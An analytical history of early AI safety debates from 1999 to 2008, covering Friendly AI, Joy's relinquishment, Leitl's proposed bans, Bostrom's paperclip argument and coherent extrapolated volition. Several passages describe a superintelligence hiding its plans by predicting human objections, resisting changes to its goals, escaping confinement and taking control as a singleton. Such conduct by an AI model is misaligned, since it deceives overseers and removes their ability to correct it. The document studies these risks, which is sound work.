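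Yudkowsky gave his best-known reply in a 2008 book chapter, where he argued that a superintelligence rewarded for smiling faces might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of them. Hibbard answered that such a capable machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and would certainly not confuse them with molecular pictures. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could know the difference and still have a goal that covered both. The engineers' examples would include real faces and no molecular ones, so they would not determine whether the molecular ones counted.

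Yudkowsky was right that recognising a difference is not the same as caring about it. Hibbard's machines would treat the signs of human happiness as the goal, whereas an AI of Yudkowsky's design would treat them as evidence about the goal. But Yudkowsky's AI would also have to learn from a limited number of examples, so it might misunderstand what they were evidence for and apply that misunderstanding in situations its programmers had never considered. In 2003, Hibbard criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines for being too vague about what a safe AI should value and for neglecting politics.

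### A design without a program

Nobody could have built a Friendly AI from the book. Its diagrams are boxes and arrows, and Yudkowsky warned that a box marked "Fulfill user requests" might stand for a complex of memories and experience. He relied on a separate theory of general intelligence to supply the mind that would have these goals. Even the rule against concealment requires an AI that understands what its programmers believe about it, which no AI could do in 2001.

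Nobody could test the design. *What is Friendly AI?* acknowledges that no project had achieved real AI, and that the institute knew of only one advanced enough to take even "baby steps" toward Friendliness. It also admits that nobody could yet say with certainty whether Friendly AI was possible. It claims that making an AI Friendly would take little extra effort compared with creating AI at all, but this was a guess, since nobody had done either. The institute also believed that true AI could arrive within ten years, which proved too optimistic.

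Yudkowsky did not try to prove that the design would work. He wrote that he usually distrusted mathematics, and that any kind of thinking simple enough to formalise was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He may have been right about intelligence, but this distrust left his safety argument without precise steps that critics could check. Even if an AI had no wish to corrupt its own goals, as he argued, it might still corrupt them by accident over thousands of redesigns. He expected such accidents to become rarer as the AI grew more intelligent, but he could not estimate how rare they would be.

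The content of Friendliness was also unfinished. Yudkowsky sometimes summed it up as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but said this summary was for human readers and would not make sense to a young AI. His emphasis on individual choice also raised hard cases. He quoted a passage from the novelist Greg Egan about a citizen who goes mad and may suffer for tens of thousands of years, because nobody can intervene without consent and the citizen is too damaged to give it. Yudkowsky asked whether people could authorise help in advance, and classed the problem as "fine detail".

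In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced this account of the goals a Friendly AI should have with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He later told readers of his personal website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share.

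## Could AI research be slowed down? Joy, Leitl and the Friendly AI answer, 2000–2002

Friendly AI was a way to build a superintelligence safely, but it left open whether anyone should build one. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that some technologies were too dangerous to develop. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, described the essay as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement to give up the dangerous research, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

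### Joy's proposal and the Extropian reply

Joy had already explained why he was worried in *technology and humanity reach crossroads*, a short talk of October 1999. He argued that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons often required large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. The new technologies would be small and portable, and small groups could use them.

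This also makes relinquishment hard to enforce. At a Stanford symposium that April, Joy pointed to arms control treaties and their inspections as a model and mentioned strict liability for companies, but gave few details. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant, but by Joy's own account the new technologies would not need anything so conspicuous.

Max More replied in May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future* (2000). He thought there was practically no chance that six billion people would all agree to give up technologies that promised both medical benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everybody else. He accepted narrower precautions, such as Drexler's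 idea of nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient. But he expected reckless developers to ignore them, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and build defences. He hoped people would avoid a conflict with intelligent machines by gradually absorbing the technology into their bodies and organisations.

More also called relinquishment unethical. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that happens every day, which new technologies might end. This is a real argument against delay, but a limited one. Over 50 million people died each year at the time, so even if the technologies could have prevented every death, a ten-year delay would have led to about 500 million deaths, a twelfth of the people then alive. Counting only people alive at the time, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage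 points. More would not have accepted this calculation, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it might not be the right choice for someone who valued knowledge and progress.

### Relinquishment or selective support

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered Joy by name, objecting to his use of "we". He argued that a humanity united enough to give up AI could end world hunger much more easily. At most, the United States and many other countries might ban it. Computers would keep getting faster, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons as a test of any claim that it could give up computing.

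Yudkowsky distinguished between stopping an invention and limiting its use. A ban on human cloning might succeed if it kept cloning rare and expensive, but a ban on AI would have to keep every project from succeeding, because one self-improving AI could be enough to change everything.

He thought relinquishment appealed to people because they run from a threat without comparing risks. One policy might have a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction, while another has a fixed 20% risk. Frightened people might choose the first for its chance of escape, although its total risk is 85.5%. The arithmetic is right, but it supports the case for Friendly AI only if Friendly AI is the 20% option, which its critics doubted.

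Yudkowsky had another reason not to wait. Faster computers let programmers create an AI with less understanding, because they can replace design with brute-force methods such as simulated evolution, but making the AI Friendly takes as much understanding as before. He thought that in 2001 anybody clever enough to build an AI would probably be clever enough to make it Friendly. Later, less able programmers might be able to build an AI but not make it Friendly. Humanity might then survive ten leading projects, he guessed, but not a hundred. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough.

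This argument leaves out the main benefit of waiting, more time for researchers to develop a theory of Friendliness. Less able programmers could then apply a theory they could not have invented. Yudkowsky did say that safety might come to depend on how widely a workable theory had spread, but he did not count the extra years to produce one as a reason for delay.

He also opposed regulation. He expected Congress or a committee to demand something like Asimov's laws, because rules that sound unbreakable are reassuring. He also doubted that a court could check whether programmers had followed a good theory. He compared this to a law requiring well-organised code, which would lead programmers to write code that only looked well organised. He argued that a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board would impose its mistakes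 on all the other projects. With many projects in the lead, though, at least one could easily be less competent than the board, and the least competent project might be the one that killed everybody.

Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding up its development. People could do some good this way without first winning political power. The Singularity Institute followed this policy by running its own Friendly AI project and trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas.

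Nick Bostrom proposed a broader version in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He defined such a risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential, a definition Yudkowsky adopted. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible sudden disasters. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. His principle of differential technological development was that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. For example, they should try to have vaccines before biological weapons.

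Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed that superintelligence should preferably come before nanotechnology, because it could help people survive nanotechnology, which would do little to make superintelligence safe. Bostrom allowed an exception if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading, which nanotechnology would make easier. His principle also called for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, whereas Yudkowsky recommended only the speeding up. Someone who accepted Bostrom's principle but considered AI the dangerous technology and uploading the protective one would hold a position close to Eugen Leitl's.

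### Leitl's case against building it

In June 2002 Lee Corbin argued on the Extropians list that somebody would build a superhuman AI, so people should encourage the builders to make it friendly. Leitl answered on 8 June, in a thread headed *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, that "someone somewhere will do this" assumed that this was certain and that nobody could intervene. He wanted to restrict the most dangerous experiments while people were still slow, biological and dependent on one planet, and to develop technologies that would make people less vulnerable. But he thought machines with the intelligence of insects or small mammals were fairly safe.

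Leitl's reason was that any self-improving AI that took off was, as he put it the next day, "defaulted for Blight". He took the name from a malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels and used it for an AI that would destroy life on Earth as a side effect of its growth and then expand into space. He thought the AI's development would pass through enormous, uncharted complexity, and that no human could predict where it would lead. In his view, Yudkowsky was claiming to constrain something unknowable.

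Yudkowsky denied claiming that Friendly AI required control over an AI's whole path of growth, and said Leitl had invented the idea. The design relied on the AI to find and correct its own mistakes. Yudkowsky also did not accept that a team clever enough to build a self-improving AI would by default fail to make it Friendly. But Leitl could have replied that nobody knew how to check whether the team had succeeded.

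Leitl also thought people could influence when a Singularity began and how fast it moved at first. He pictured it as growth from separate starting points, and thought people could reduce the number of these points and weaken the feedback that drove the growth. If twenty projects each have a 5% chance per year of starting a runaway AI, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 64%. With two projects, it takes ten years to reach 64%. Weaker feedback would give people more time to respond once an AI had begun to improve itself.

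Yudkowsky called the hope of a gentler start "wishful thinking" and complained that Leitl had not connected his variables to anything people could do, asking whether it would take an act of Congress or a magic wand. But Yudkowsky's own *Creating Friendly AI* had described a way to interrupt a takeoff, using a program that counts an AI's improvements to itself. If the AI normally makes 1,000 a day and suddenly makes 50,000 without the programmers' approval, it stops improving itself and calls for help. If it still goes on to 51,000, it saves its work and shuts down. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift, since a more advanced AI would have to agree to it, but he recommended it for every self-improving system. A regulator could have required it, though Yudkowsky would have disliked that.

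### Whose AI would it be?

Leitl did not think good intentions were enough to justify building a superintelligence. On 8 June he told Yudkowsky, "I don't trust anybody's judgement on this." He feared that a very small group would put its own idea of consensus into an AI, which would then enforce it despotically on the group's behalf.

Yudkowsky agreed that no programmer should have that influence, and said that Friendly AI was meant to prevent it. He argued that copying a larger group's opinions would not solve the problem, because even a two-thirds majority of all thinking beings on Earth could make a moral mistake. The AI had to learn how people reach moral judgements, including how they decide which judgements a programmer may legitimately pass on to it.

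Yudkowsky used Leitl's statement that morality is not absolute as an example. He asked Leitl to imagine an AI that watched Leitl make the statement, watched Yudkowsky decide whether to believe it, and watched other list members decide whether they wanted Yudkowsky to be persuaded. The AI might learn from this what makes a moral argument convincing, without adopting either man's conclusion. The next day, Yudkowsky wrote that if Leitl turned out to be the saner of the two, a Friendly AI should have no special reason to listen to Yudkowsky, even if Yudkowsky had built it.

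This is a good answer to the charge that Yudkowsky wanted to impose his opinions, but not to Leitl's distrust of everybody's competence. Programmers still have to choose whom the AI watches, what it should count as a good argument and what it should dismiss as a human weakness. If they choose badly, the AI may learn the wrong process from good examples. When Leitl repeated that he trusted no human to build such a machine, Yudkowsky told him to "turn the problem over to a Friendly AI", which people would first have to build.

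### The objection to perfect enforcement

Leitl considered absolute control by a superintelligence "intrinsically evil", however good its rules were. People adapt their moral agreements over time, and he expected perfect enforcement of a fixed agreement to cause stagnation. If the rules could change, he thought pressure and gradual drift would corrupt them.

He was attacking the Sysop, the superintelligence that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2000 to police all other minds. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop was a separate speculation about what a Friendly AI might do, and that a Friendly AI could be less intelligent than the beings around it and have no power over them. He wrote that he had stopped promoting the Sysop and should never have raised the subject. Ames (2002), another participant, had opposed any attempt to restrict the research and wrote that relinquishment meant suicide. In another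 message, Ames called Friendly AI a specific design and the Sysop only one speculation among many.

The separation is correct, but it reassured Leitl less than it might seem to. Yudkowsky also said that a Friendly AI must be able to serve as a singleton, a single agency that makes the world's highest decisions, if that proved necessary. He wanted the AI to make that choice because he thought the choice was beyond human intelligence. Leitl answered that building an entity to make the decision was itself a decision.

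Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between threatening an attacker with prison and making his gun fail, except that threats cause more fear and suffering. He rejected altering people's thoughts, which he called entirely evil. He asked, for example, why making slavery physically impossible would be worse than outlawing and punishing it. But the history of slavery also supports Leitl. Before the American Civil War the law protected slavery, and perfect enforcement would have stopped the people who broke it by helping slaves escape. Yudkowsky could answer that a Friendly AI would keep improving its morality and would not have enforced such a law, but that answer depends on the AI recognising moral errors that most people of its time do not.

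### Could uploading come first?

Leitl wanted people to become faster and less fragile by moving into computers. They could then meet a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players". According to Yudkowsky, Leitl had once described a small group of uploads who would refuse to make themselves more intelligent, scan millions of other people, distribute them across the Solar System and only then allow the Singularity. Leitl called this an improvised scenario, too idiotic to put up for general discussion. He rejected Yudkowsky's claim that it involved uploading people by force, but accepted that those who declined might die.

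Yudkowsky considered it almost impossible for uploading to come before AI. A world with enough computing power to upload millions of people would have plenty of spare computers for somebody to build an AI on. Preventing this would require a world government that controlled every computer, and he doubted that even a government like that would succeed.

His argument is strong if programmers need only about as much computing power as a brain has. It is weaker against the scenario he was criticising, because according to him the millions of scanned people would be suspended, and storing them would take memory but not the processing power needed to run them. Leitl also thought that creating an AI would take far more computing than running one, because he did not believe a team could write a mind by hand. He expected a mind's abilities to lie in an enormous pattern of data, which programmers could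 find only by repeating part of evolution's work. A brain scan supplies such a pattern without the search. If Leitl was right, the first upload might need much less hardware than the first AI. Even so, the uploads would have to stop everyone else from using the same computers to search for an AI, and from copying and modifying uploaded minds.

### What a ban would have to do

Yudkowsky repeatedly asked Leitl for an alternative. On 9 June Leitl wrote, "I don't have a specific scenario." Yudkowsky answered that an attempt to slow AI would stop university and nonprofit research first, then commercial research, then military research, and would stop research in democracies before research in rogue states. He asked Leitl to "sketch us a scenario" with real events in it.

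A few days later someone else got a more practical answer. Smigrodzki (2002), in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, preferred Leitl's aims but thought Yudkowsky was probably right, and asked how many policemen and soldiers, and what kind of laws, a ban would need. Leitl said he had no time for a proper analysis, but suggested these measures:

- Make software companies liable for insecure systems and break up monopolies, so that a runaway AI would find fewer computers to take over.
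- Build networks that operators can monitor and divide, with separate circuits for shutting them down.
- Track published research, purchases of hardware and competent AI researchers.
- Allow dangerous research only under strict containment.

Leitl wrote that these measures guaranteed nothing but would reduce the risk, with tolerable drawbacks. He compared them to the regulation of genetic engineering with dangerous microbes, work that requires experts, special supplies and large facilities. A big AI project would need those too, and he thought nobody could hide one. His case for controls was therefore stronger than Joy's, because Joy feared technologies that small groups could use.

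Smigrodzki replied that network security would slow an AI's spread but not its creation, because most researchers planned to work on local machines. He expected desktop computers to match the brain by 2020. To prevent AI after that, governments would have to watch every computer and programmer, and either unite with China and Russia or fight them. Otherwise, military laboratories would build it. Leitl called the 2020 date bogus, said the necessary hardware would not exist before 2040, and did not expect human-level AI for decades. He was right on two points. Training the most capable AI now takes very large data centres, and what the systems learn is stored in numbers that nobody wrote by hand. But once somebody has trained such a system, others can copy it and run it on much less hardware, so a ban would also have to stop the copies.

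The argument from leakage is strongest against a ban that only careful people obey. Suppose a careful project's AI turns out well 50% of the time and a careless project's AI 5% of the time. If careful projects have a 60% chance of finishing first, the chance of a good outcome is 32%. If a ban reduces their chance of finishing first to 10%, the chance of a good outcome falls to 9.5%.

The ban might also give uploading or some other protection time to arrive. Call the chance of this *d*, and suppose that things then turn out well 80% of the time. The chance of a good outcome under the ban is

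0.8*d* + 0.095(1 − *d*)

This exceeds 32% if *d* is more than about 0.32. So a leaky ban can be worth having, but only if the delay has a good chance of producing something useful.

Leitl would also have rejected the 50% figure. If careful projects do no better than careless ones, it makes no difference which finishes first, and any chance of a better alternative justifies the delay. So Yudkowsky's argument could persuade only someone who already believed that careful programmers could make an AI much safer. Yudkowsky believed this in 2002, though by 2025 he too was calling for a halt.

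Leakage is also weak evidence about a ban that governments enforce. Suppose the first AI needs a billion dollars' worth of computers, which inspectors can find, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The same power would cost about a million dollars after 20 years and about a thousand after 40. Better software could shorten these times. Such a ban could not last forever without controls on computers themselves, but Leitl wanted it only until people were less vulnerable. Whether governments would cooperate for long enough is a political question. Their record with nuclear weapons does not settle it, since they have not abolished the weapons but only nine countries have them.

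Yudkowsky's demand for specifics was fair, and Leitl's measures were a workable start on delaying AI. But Leitl never explained how governments would agree to enforce them, how long they would have to last or how uploading would arrive in time. When Yudkowsky asked how the period of danger would end, Leitl said only that people would keep blocking particular routes to AI until they felt safe. Yudkowsky said he would choose whichever scenario was detailed enough for people to examine. That is a sensible way to choose between plans for the same task, but a detailed plan can still be more dangerous than an incomplete proposal to wait.

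Hal Finney, another member of the list, pointed out that both men assumed significant progress towards AI fairly soon, and said he saw little evidence for this. He thought people might face severe problems with nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement long before AI became a threat. Smigrodzki asked Leitl how current Friendly AI projects could be both dangerous and too incompetent to get started. Leitl answered that no current project was a threat, and that if he thought one had a chance, he would be using explosives instead of words. He said he was arguing because the ideas might inspire more capable people.

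*SIAI critique*, a response to the Singularity Institute, addressed the politics that Leitl had left vague. It argued that wealthy companies and governments would acquire well-meaning researchers' breakthroughs and build AIs to serve profit or power. It therefore called for a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development. Unlike Leitl's ban, this regulation would allow people to build a superhuman AI, provided that its values protected everyone.

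## What should a Friendly AI want? From discovered morality to extrapolated volition, 1999–2008

Leitl trusted nobody's judgement about what a superintelligence should do. In the 1990s Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to find out what was right and then do it, so he thought it would not need anyone's judgement. By 2004 he wanted it to act on the judgement humanity would reach if people knew more and thought better.

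### An AI that works out what is right

In December 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the Powers would look for a goal that justified itself. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". In February of that year, he had explained why he preferred goals that an AI reasoned out for itself to goals that programmers imposed at the start. He worried that an AI might go insane if a built-in goal and its own reasoned version of that goal had different priorities. He thought the consequences of failure would keep an AI cautious about changing its goals until it became superintelligent and "fallibility is no longer an issue".

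He also had an argument for building such a mind without knowing what it would conclude. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it from memory as he had held it in 1997. In premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or nothing matters.
2. If nothing matters, all choices are equally good, so this possibility cannot favour one choice over another.
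3. People should therefore act as if something matters.
4. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to establish what it is, so finding out probably takes a superintelligence.
5. A superintelligence that finds the answer will act on it.
6. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do.

Let *p* be the probability that something matters, and *V* the value of an action if it does. The action's expected value is then *pV* + (1 − *p*) × 0, so the action with the highest *V* is the best choice whatever *p* is. Anyone who objected that the AI would kill everybody faced a dilemma. Either killing everybody was right, or nothing was right and the objection failed.

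Step 2 leaves out the wishes people would still have in a world without objective values, including the wish not to die. If the action is worth *W* judged by those wishes, its expected value is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*, and the second term no longer disappears. Suppose *p* is 0.5, and that building the AI at once is worth 1 if morality is objective and −10, by people's own standards, if it is not. The expected value is then −4.5.

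Step 5 is the more serious mistake. An AI can know what people value without valuing it, just as a con man can understand what his victim loves. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could predict which of its actions people would call wrong, and use those predictions to hide its plans. It would be making no mistake of fact or logic. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had confused what people mean by "right" with an argument that would compel any mind. There may be no such argument, and if there is one, nothing guarantees that people would like its conclusion.

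Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is moved, at least a little, to do it. An internalist could say that the paperclip AI only predicts human moral judgements and never makes one of its own. Even if that is correct, it doesn't protect anybody, since the AI can still go on making paperclips. Yudkowsky later included "moral internalism is false" in a list of claims about unfriendly AI that he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, who found the wording too full of jargon to judge but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

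Step 4 also had a gap. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asked where a superintelligence without values would get its procedure for discovering morality. It might get it from the earlier AI that designed it, but that AI would have needed a source too, and so on back to the code that people wrote. If the programmers did not know how to look for morality, the AI would have nowhere to learn how.

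### Bostrom's paper of 2003

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that if moral questions have correct answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence would answer them better than people. But he did not expect it to care about the answers unless its designers gave it a goal that made them matter. Its goal could be to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or only to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. After a bad enough programming mistake, it might turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

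Bostrom thought the initial goals might determine humanity's whole future, because the first superintelligence could be powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering with it. Like Vinge, he doubted that it could be confined. He also thought its goals would not improve by themselves because, like Yudkowsky's car-painting AI, it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. It would therefore keep its original goals, whether those were friendly or only to make paperclips.

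This argument covers only deliberate changes, and Bostrom's wording allowed for that. He also limited it to minds with a clearly identified top goal. Humans may not have one, and he took that as a reason to build an AI that does. An explicit goal is easier to preserve, but that helps only if the programmers chose a good one. Bostrom recognised that they might get what they asked for but lose something essential to human flourishing, an outcome he called a false utopia.

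On whether to hurry, he concluded that the risk was lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought they would probably have to face it sooner or later and, as in his 2002 paper, he wanted it to come before nanotechnology. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity and *s* the chance that superintelligence does:

- If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is *s*.
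- If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is *n* + (1 − *n*)*s*.

With *n* at 30% and *s* at 20%, the total risk is 20% for hurrying and 44% for waiting. But this assumes that *s* is the same in both cases. If a hurried superintelligence has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, and extra years of research would reduce this to 20%, the total risk is 50% for hurrying and 44% for waiting. The two halves of Bostrom's advice can therefore conflict, and he did not say how much delay to accept for the sake of care.

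He left open exactly what friendliness should mean, though he thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He also suggested asking the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes if they had deliberated for a very long time with better memory and intelligence. Yudkowsky based a whole proposal on a similar idea the following year.

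### Fred and the two boxes

The AI in *Creating Friendly AI* was supposed to learn morality from its programmers. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted it to consult all of humanity instead and work out what people would want if they understood more. He illustrated this idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B.

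Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Knowing this would change which box he wants, but not his wish for the diamond. A helper who knows where the diamond is and still gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

Other questions take more than one fact to answer. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and somebody asks him what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and he might not recognise the person he had become by then. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance he would need a long argument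 before the answer seemed obvious, and at long distance he could not understand it.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone. Yudkowsky admitted that his definition was poetic, and explained it clause by clause:

- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the box.
- "Thought faster" includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a way of doing it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
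- "Were more the people we wished we were" discounts desires that people would disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. The AI should leave it out.
- "Had grown up farther together" includes people's influence on one another, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
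- The extrapolation should converge. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open.
- People's wishes should "cohere rather than interfere", so that the AI acts where they support one another.
- The final two clauses apply the method to itself. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires count, and whether the AI should rewrite the method or replace it altogether.

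Two other quantities limit what the AI may do. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Agreement counts for more when wishes are strong, predictable and consistent. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60%. It would, for example, if each minority preference had seven times the weight of a majority one. He gave no formula for the weights, although they would decide many cases.

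He also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should prevent people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

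Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind and decided that the influence rules need not be part of the starting design, because rules that require broad agreement also make it hard to agree on better rules. He meant CEV to be an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what people want. They might turn out to want a different procedure, or no Friendly AI at all. He imagined CEV giving humanity emergency first aid in the meantime and leaving people to decide the rest of their future.

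### Why programmers should not write the rules

A list of commandments leaves things out. Yudkowsky imagined that human psychology had 245 drives and that programmers copied ten of them into an AI. The AI would ignore the other 235 and might, for example, keep people from harm by restricting their liberty. Commandments also rely on a listener who already has human emotions and can tell what the commandments are meant to achieve.

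A fixed list also preserves the moral mistakes of whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky pointed out that many living people could remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he expected later generations to find some normal practice of 2004 just as shocking. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

To test whether a method was fair, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He could not tell them to adopt his values, because they would refuse, just as he would refuse theirs. But he could advise them to include all of humanity and to extrapolate what people would want if they knew more. He thought they might give him the same advice, so he should follow it.

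This is a good reason to distrust anyone who wants to program his own creed into an AI, but it does not make CEV neutral. Somebody still has to define "knew more" and "grown up farther together", and believers and atheists might define them differently. Yudkowsky accepted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' starting point might affect the final result. He hoped that extrapolated humanity would correct the programmers' definition. As with the self-correcting AI of 2001, however, correction works only if the first version is good enough.

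### Would people agree?

When people asked how CEV would force wishes to cohere, Yudkowsky answered that it would not. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor thinking, so more knowledge and thought should reduce them. He also suggested that hatreds tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, for example, want opposite things. But hatreds can also add up when a majority despises the same small group.

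If nothing cohered, he would have allowed the programmers to try another plausible definition of "want", but not to keep searching until they got an answer they liked. He considered three attempts reasonable and calculated that choosing among them would give the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Sixteen attempts, or four bits, seemed far too many to him. If every attempt failed, he thought the AI should conclude that humanity wanted nothing in particular.

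People would not have to agree on much for CEV to be useful. Two people who know the same facts might want very different futures but both want to prevent a plague. Yudkowsky offered no evidence about how far agreement would extend beyond such cases.

### Whose wishes count?

Yudkowsky would have started with the billions of humans alive at the time and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees later. The chimpanzees would then depend on how much humans care about them. He acknowledged that the same problem could arise among people. If only 20% of humanity turned out to care about kindness, the other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture innocent minds, or might exclude the 20% from the process. He called this "a real possibility".

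Yudkowsky refused to rule out a bad outcome with a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' values on everyone. The programmers could instead decline to start the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But he noted that an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage and veto a better world. The judge would need to tell moral progress from moral disaster, which is the problem CEV was supposed to solve.

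Others asked why the AI should not give each person what he or she would individually want. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure could choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse. He added that an individual procedure might treat a baby's undeveloped mind as final and turn it into a strange "super-infant" instead of letting it grow up. The baby example shows that "individual" needs a definition, but the argument from reversibility is weaker, because a majority could also make its first decision permanent. Yudkowsky himself expected that the successor to CEV might impose some rights on all later generations.

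### Could anyone compute it?

A model detailed enough to predict a person's moral development might itself be a conscious person. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would need only approximate predictions about humanity as a whole. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something without knowing what any one of them would decide.

Opinion polls rely on the same effect. If each of 1,000 people independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agree will usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of 80%. With billions of people, the uncertainty almost vanishes. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If the AI is wrong about how education changes people's values, it will make the same error about everyone, so a larger population will not correct it. Yudkowsky also worried that avoiding conscious simulations might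 bias the results, and told his questioner to ask again in a year.

He did not explain how to program any of this. He thought choosing what the AI should want was easier than building an AI that would reliably want it, and he feared that people would enjoy arguing about the first problem and neglect the second. He therefore charged people on his SL4 list for speculating about what CEV would decide. A $10 donation to the Singularity Institute allowed 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity.

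### Dating the change of mind

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of blog essays about his early mistakes. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (19 September), he warned that he did not trust his memory and found his old writing too painful to reread, so the archived messages provide an independent check on his recollections.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, presumably had this preference, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored it. So he began to design a fallback morality in case the AI found no objective one. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan, and even in 2002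 he was not sure that his old plan would have failed.

The dated texts support most of this:

- On 12 December 1999 Yudkowsky still described the purpose of AI as creating something smarter than people, and wrote that nobody knew what would come afterwards.
- In March 2000 he told den Otter that the Sysop would have default instructions in case it found no objective morality. This is the fallback he remembered, although it came four months before the institute was founded, so concern for Atkins as its funder was probably not what first gave him the idea.
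- By 28 September 2000, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he was discussing an AI whose every task served Friendliness as its supergoal.
- On 25 January 2002, in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he argued that very intelligent minds need never run out of fun, but added that if there was an objective morality, fun would probably have nothing to do with it.
- In May 2004 he considered it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover.

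So he changed what he wanted to build during 2000, but still considered the theory behind the old plan possible for at least another year or two. In the 2004 text he wrote that he made his mistake about morality at sixteen and admitted the problem at twenty. He was born in September 1979, which also suggests that he admitted it between September 1999 and September 2000.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he attributed the final break to the idea of an optimization process, a system that steers the future towards whatever its goals favour. The same system with different goals would steer towards a different future, and greater intelligence would not correct those goals. He did not say exactly when he had this insight, but he was already using the term "optimization process" in the 2004 text.

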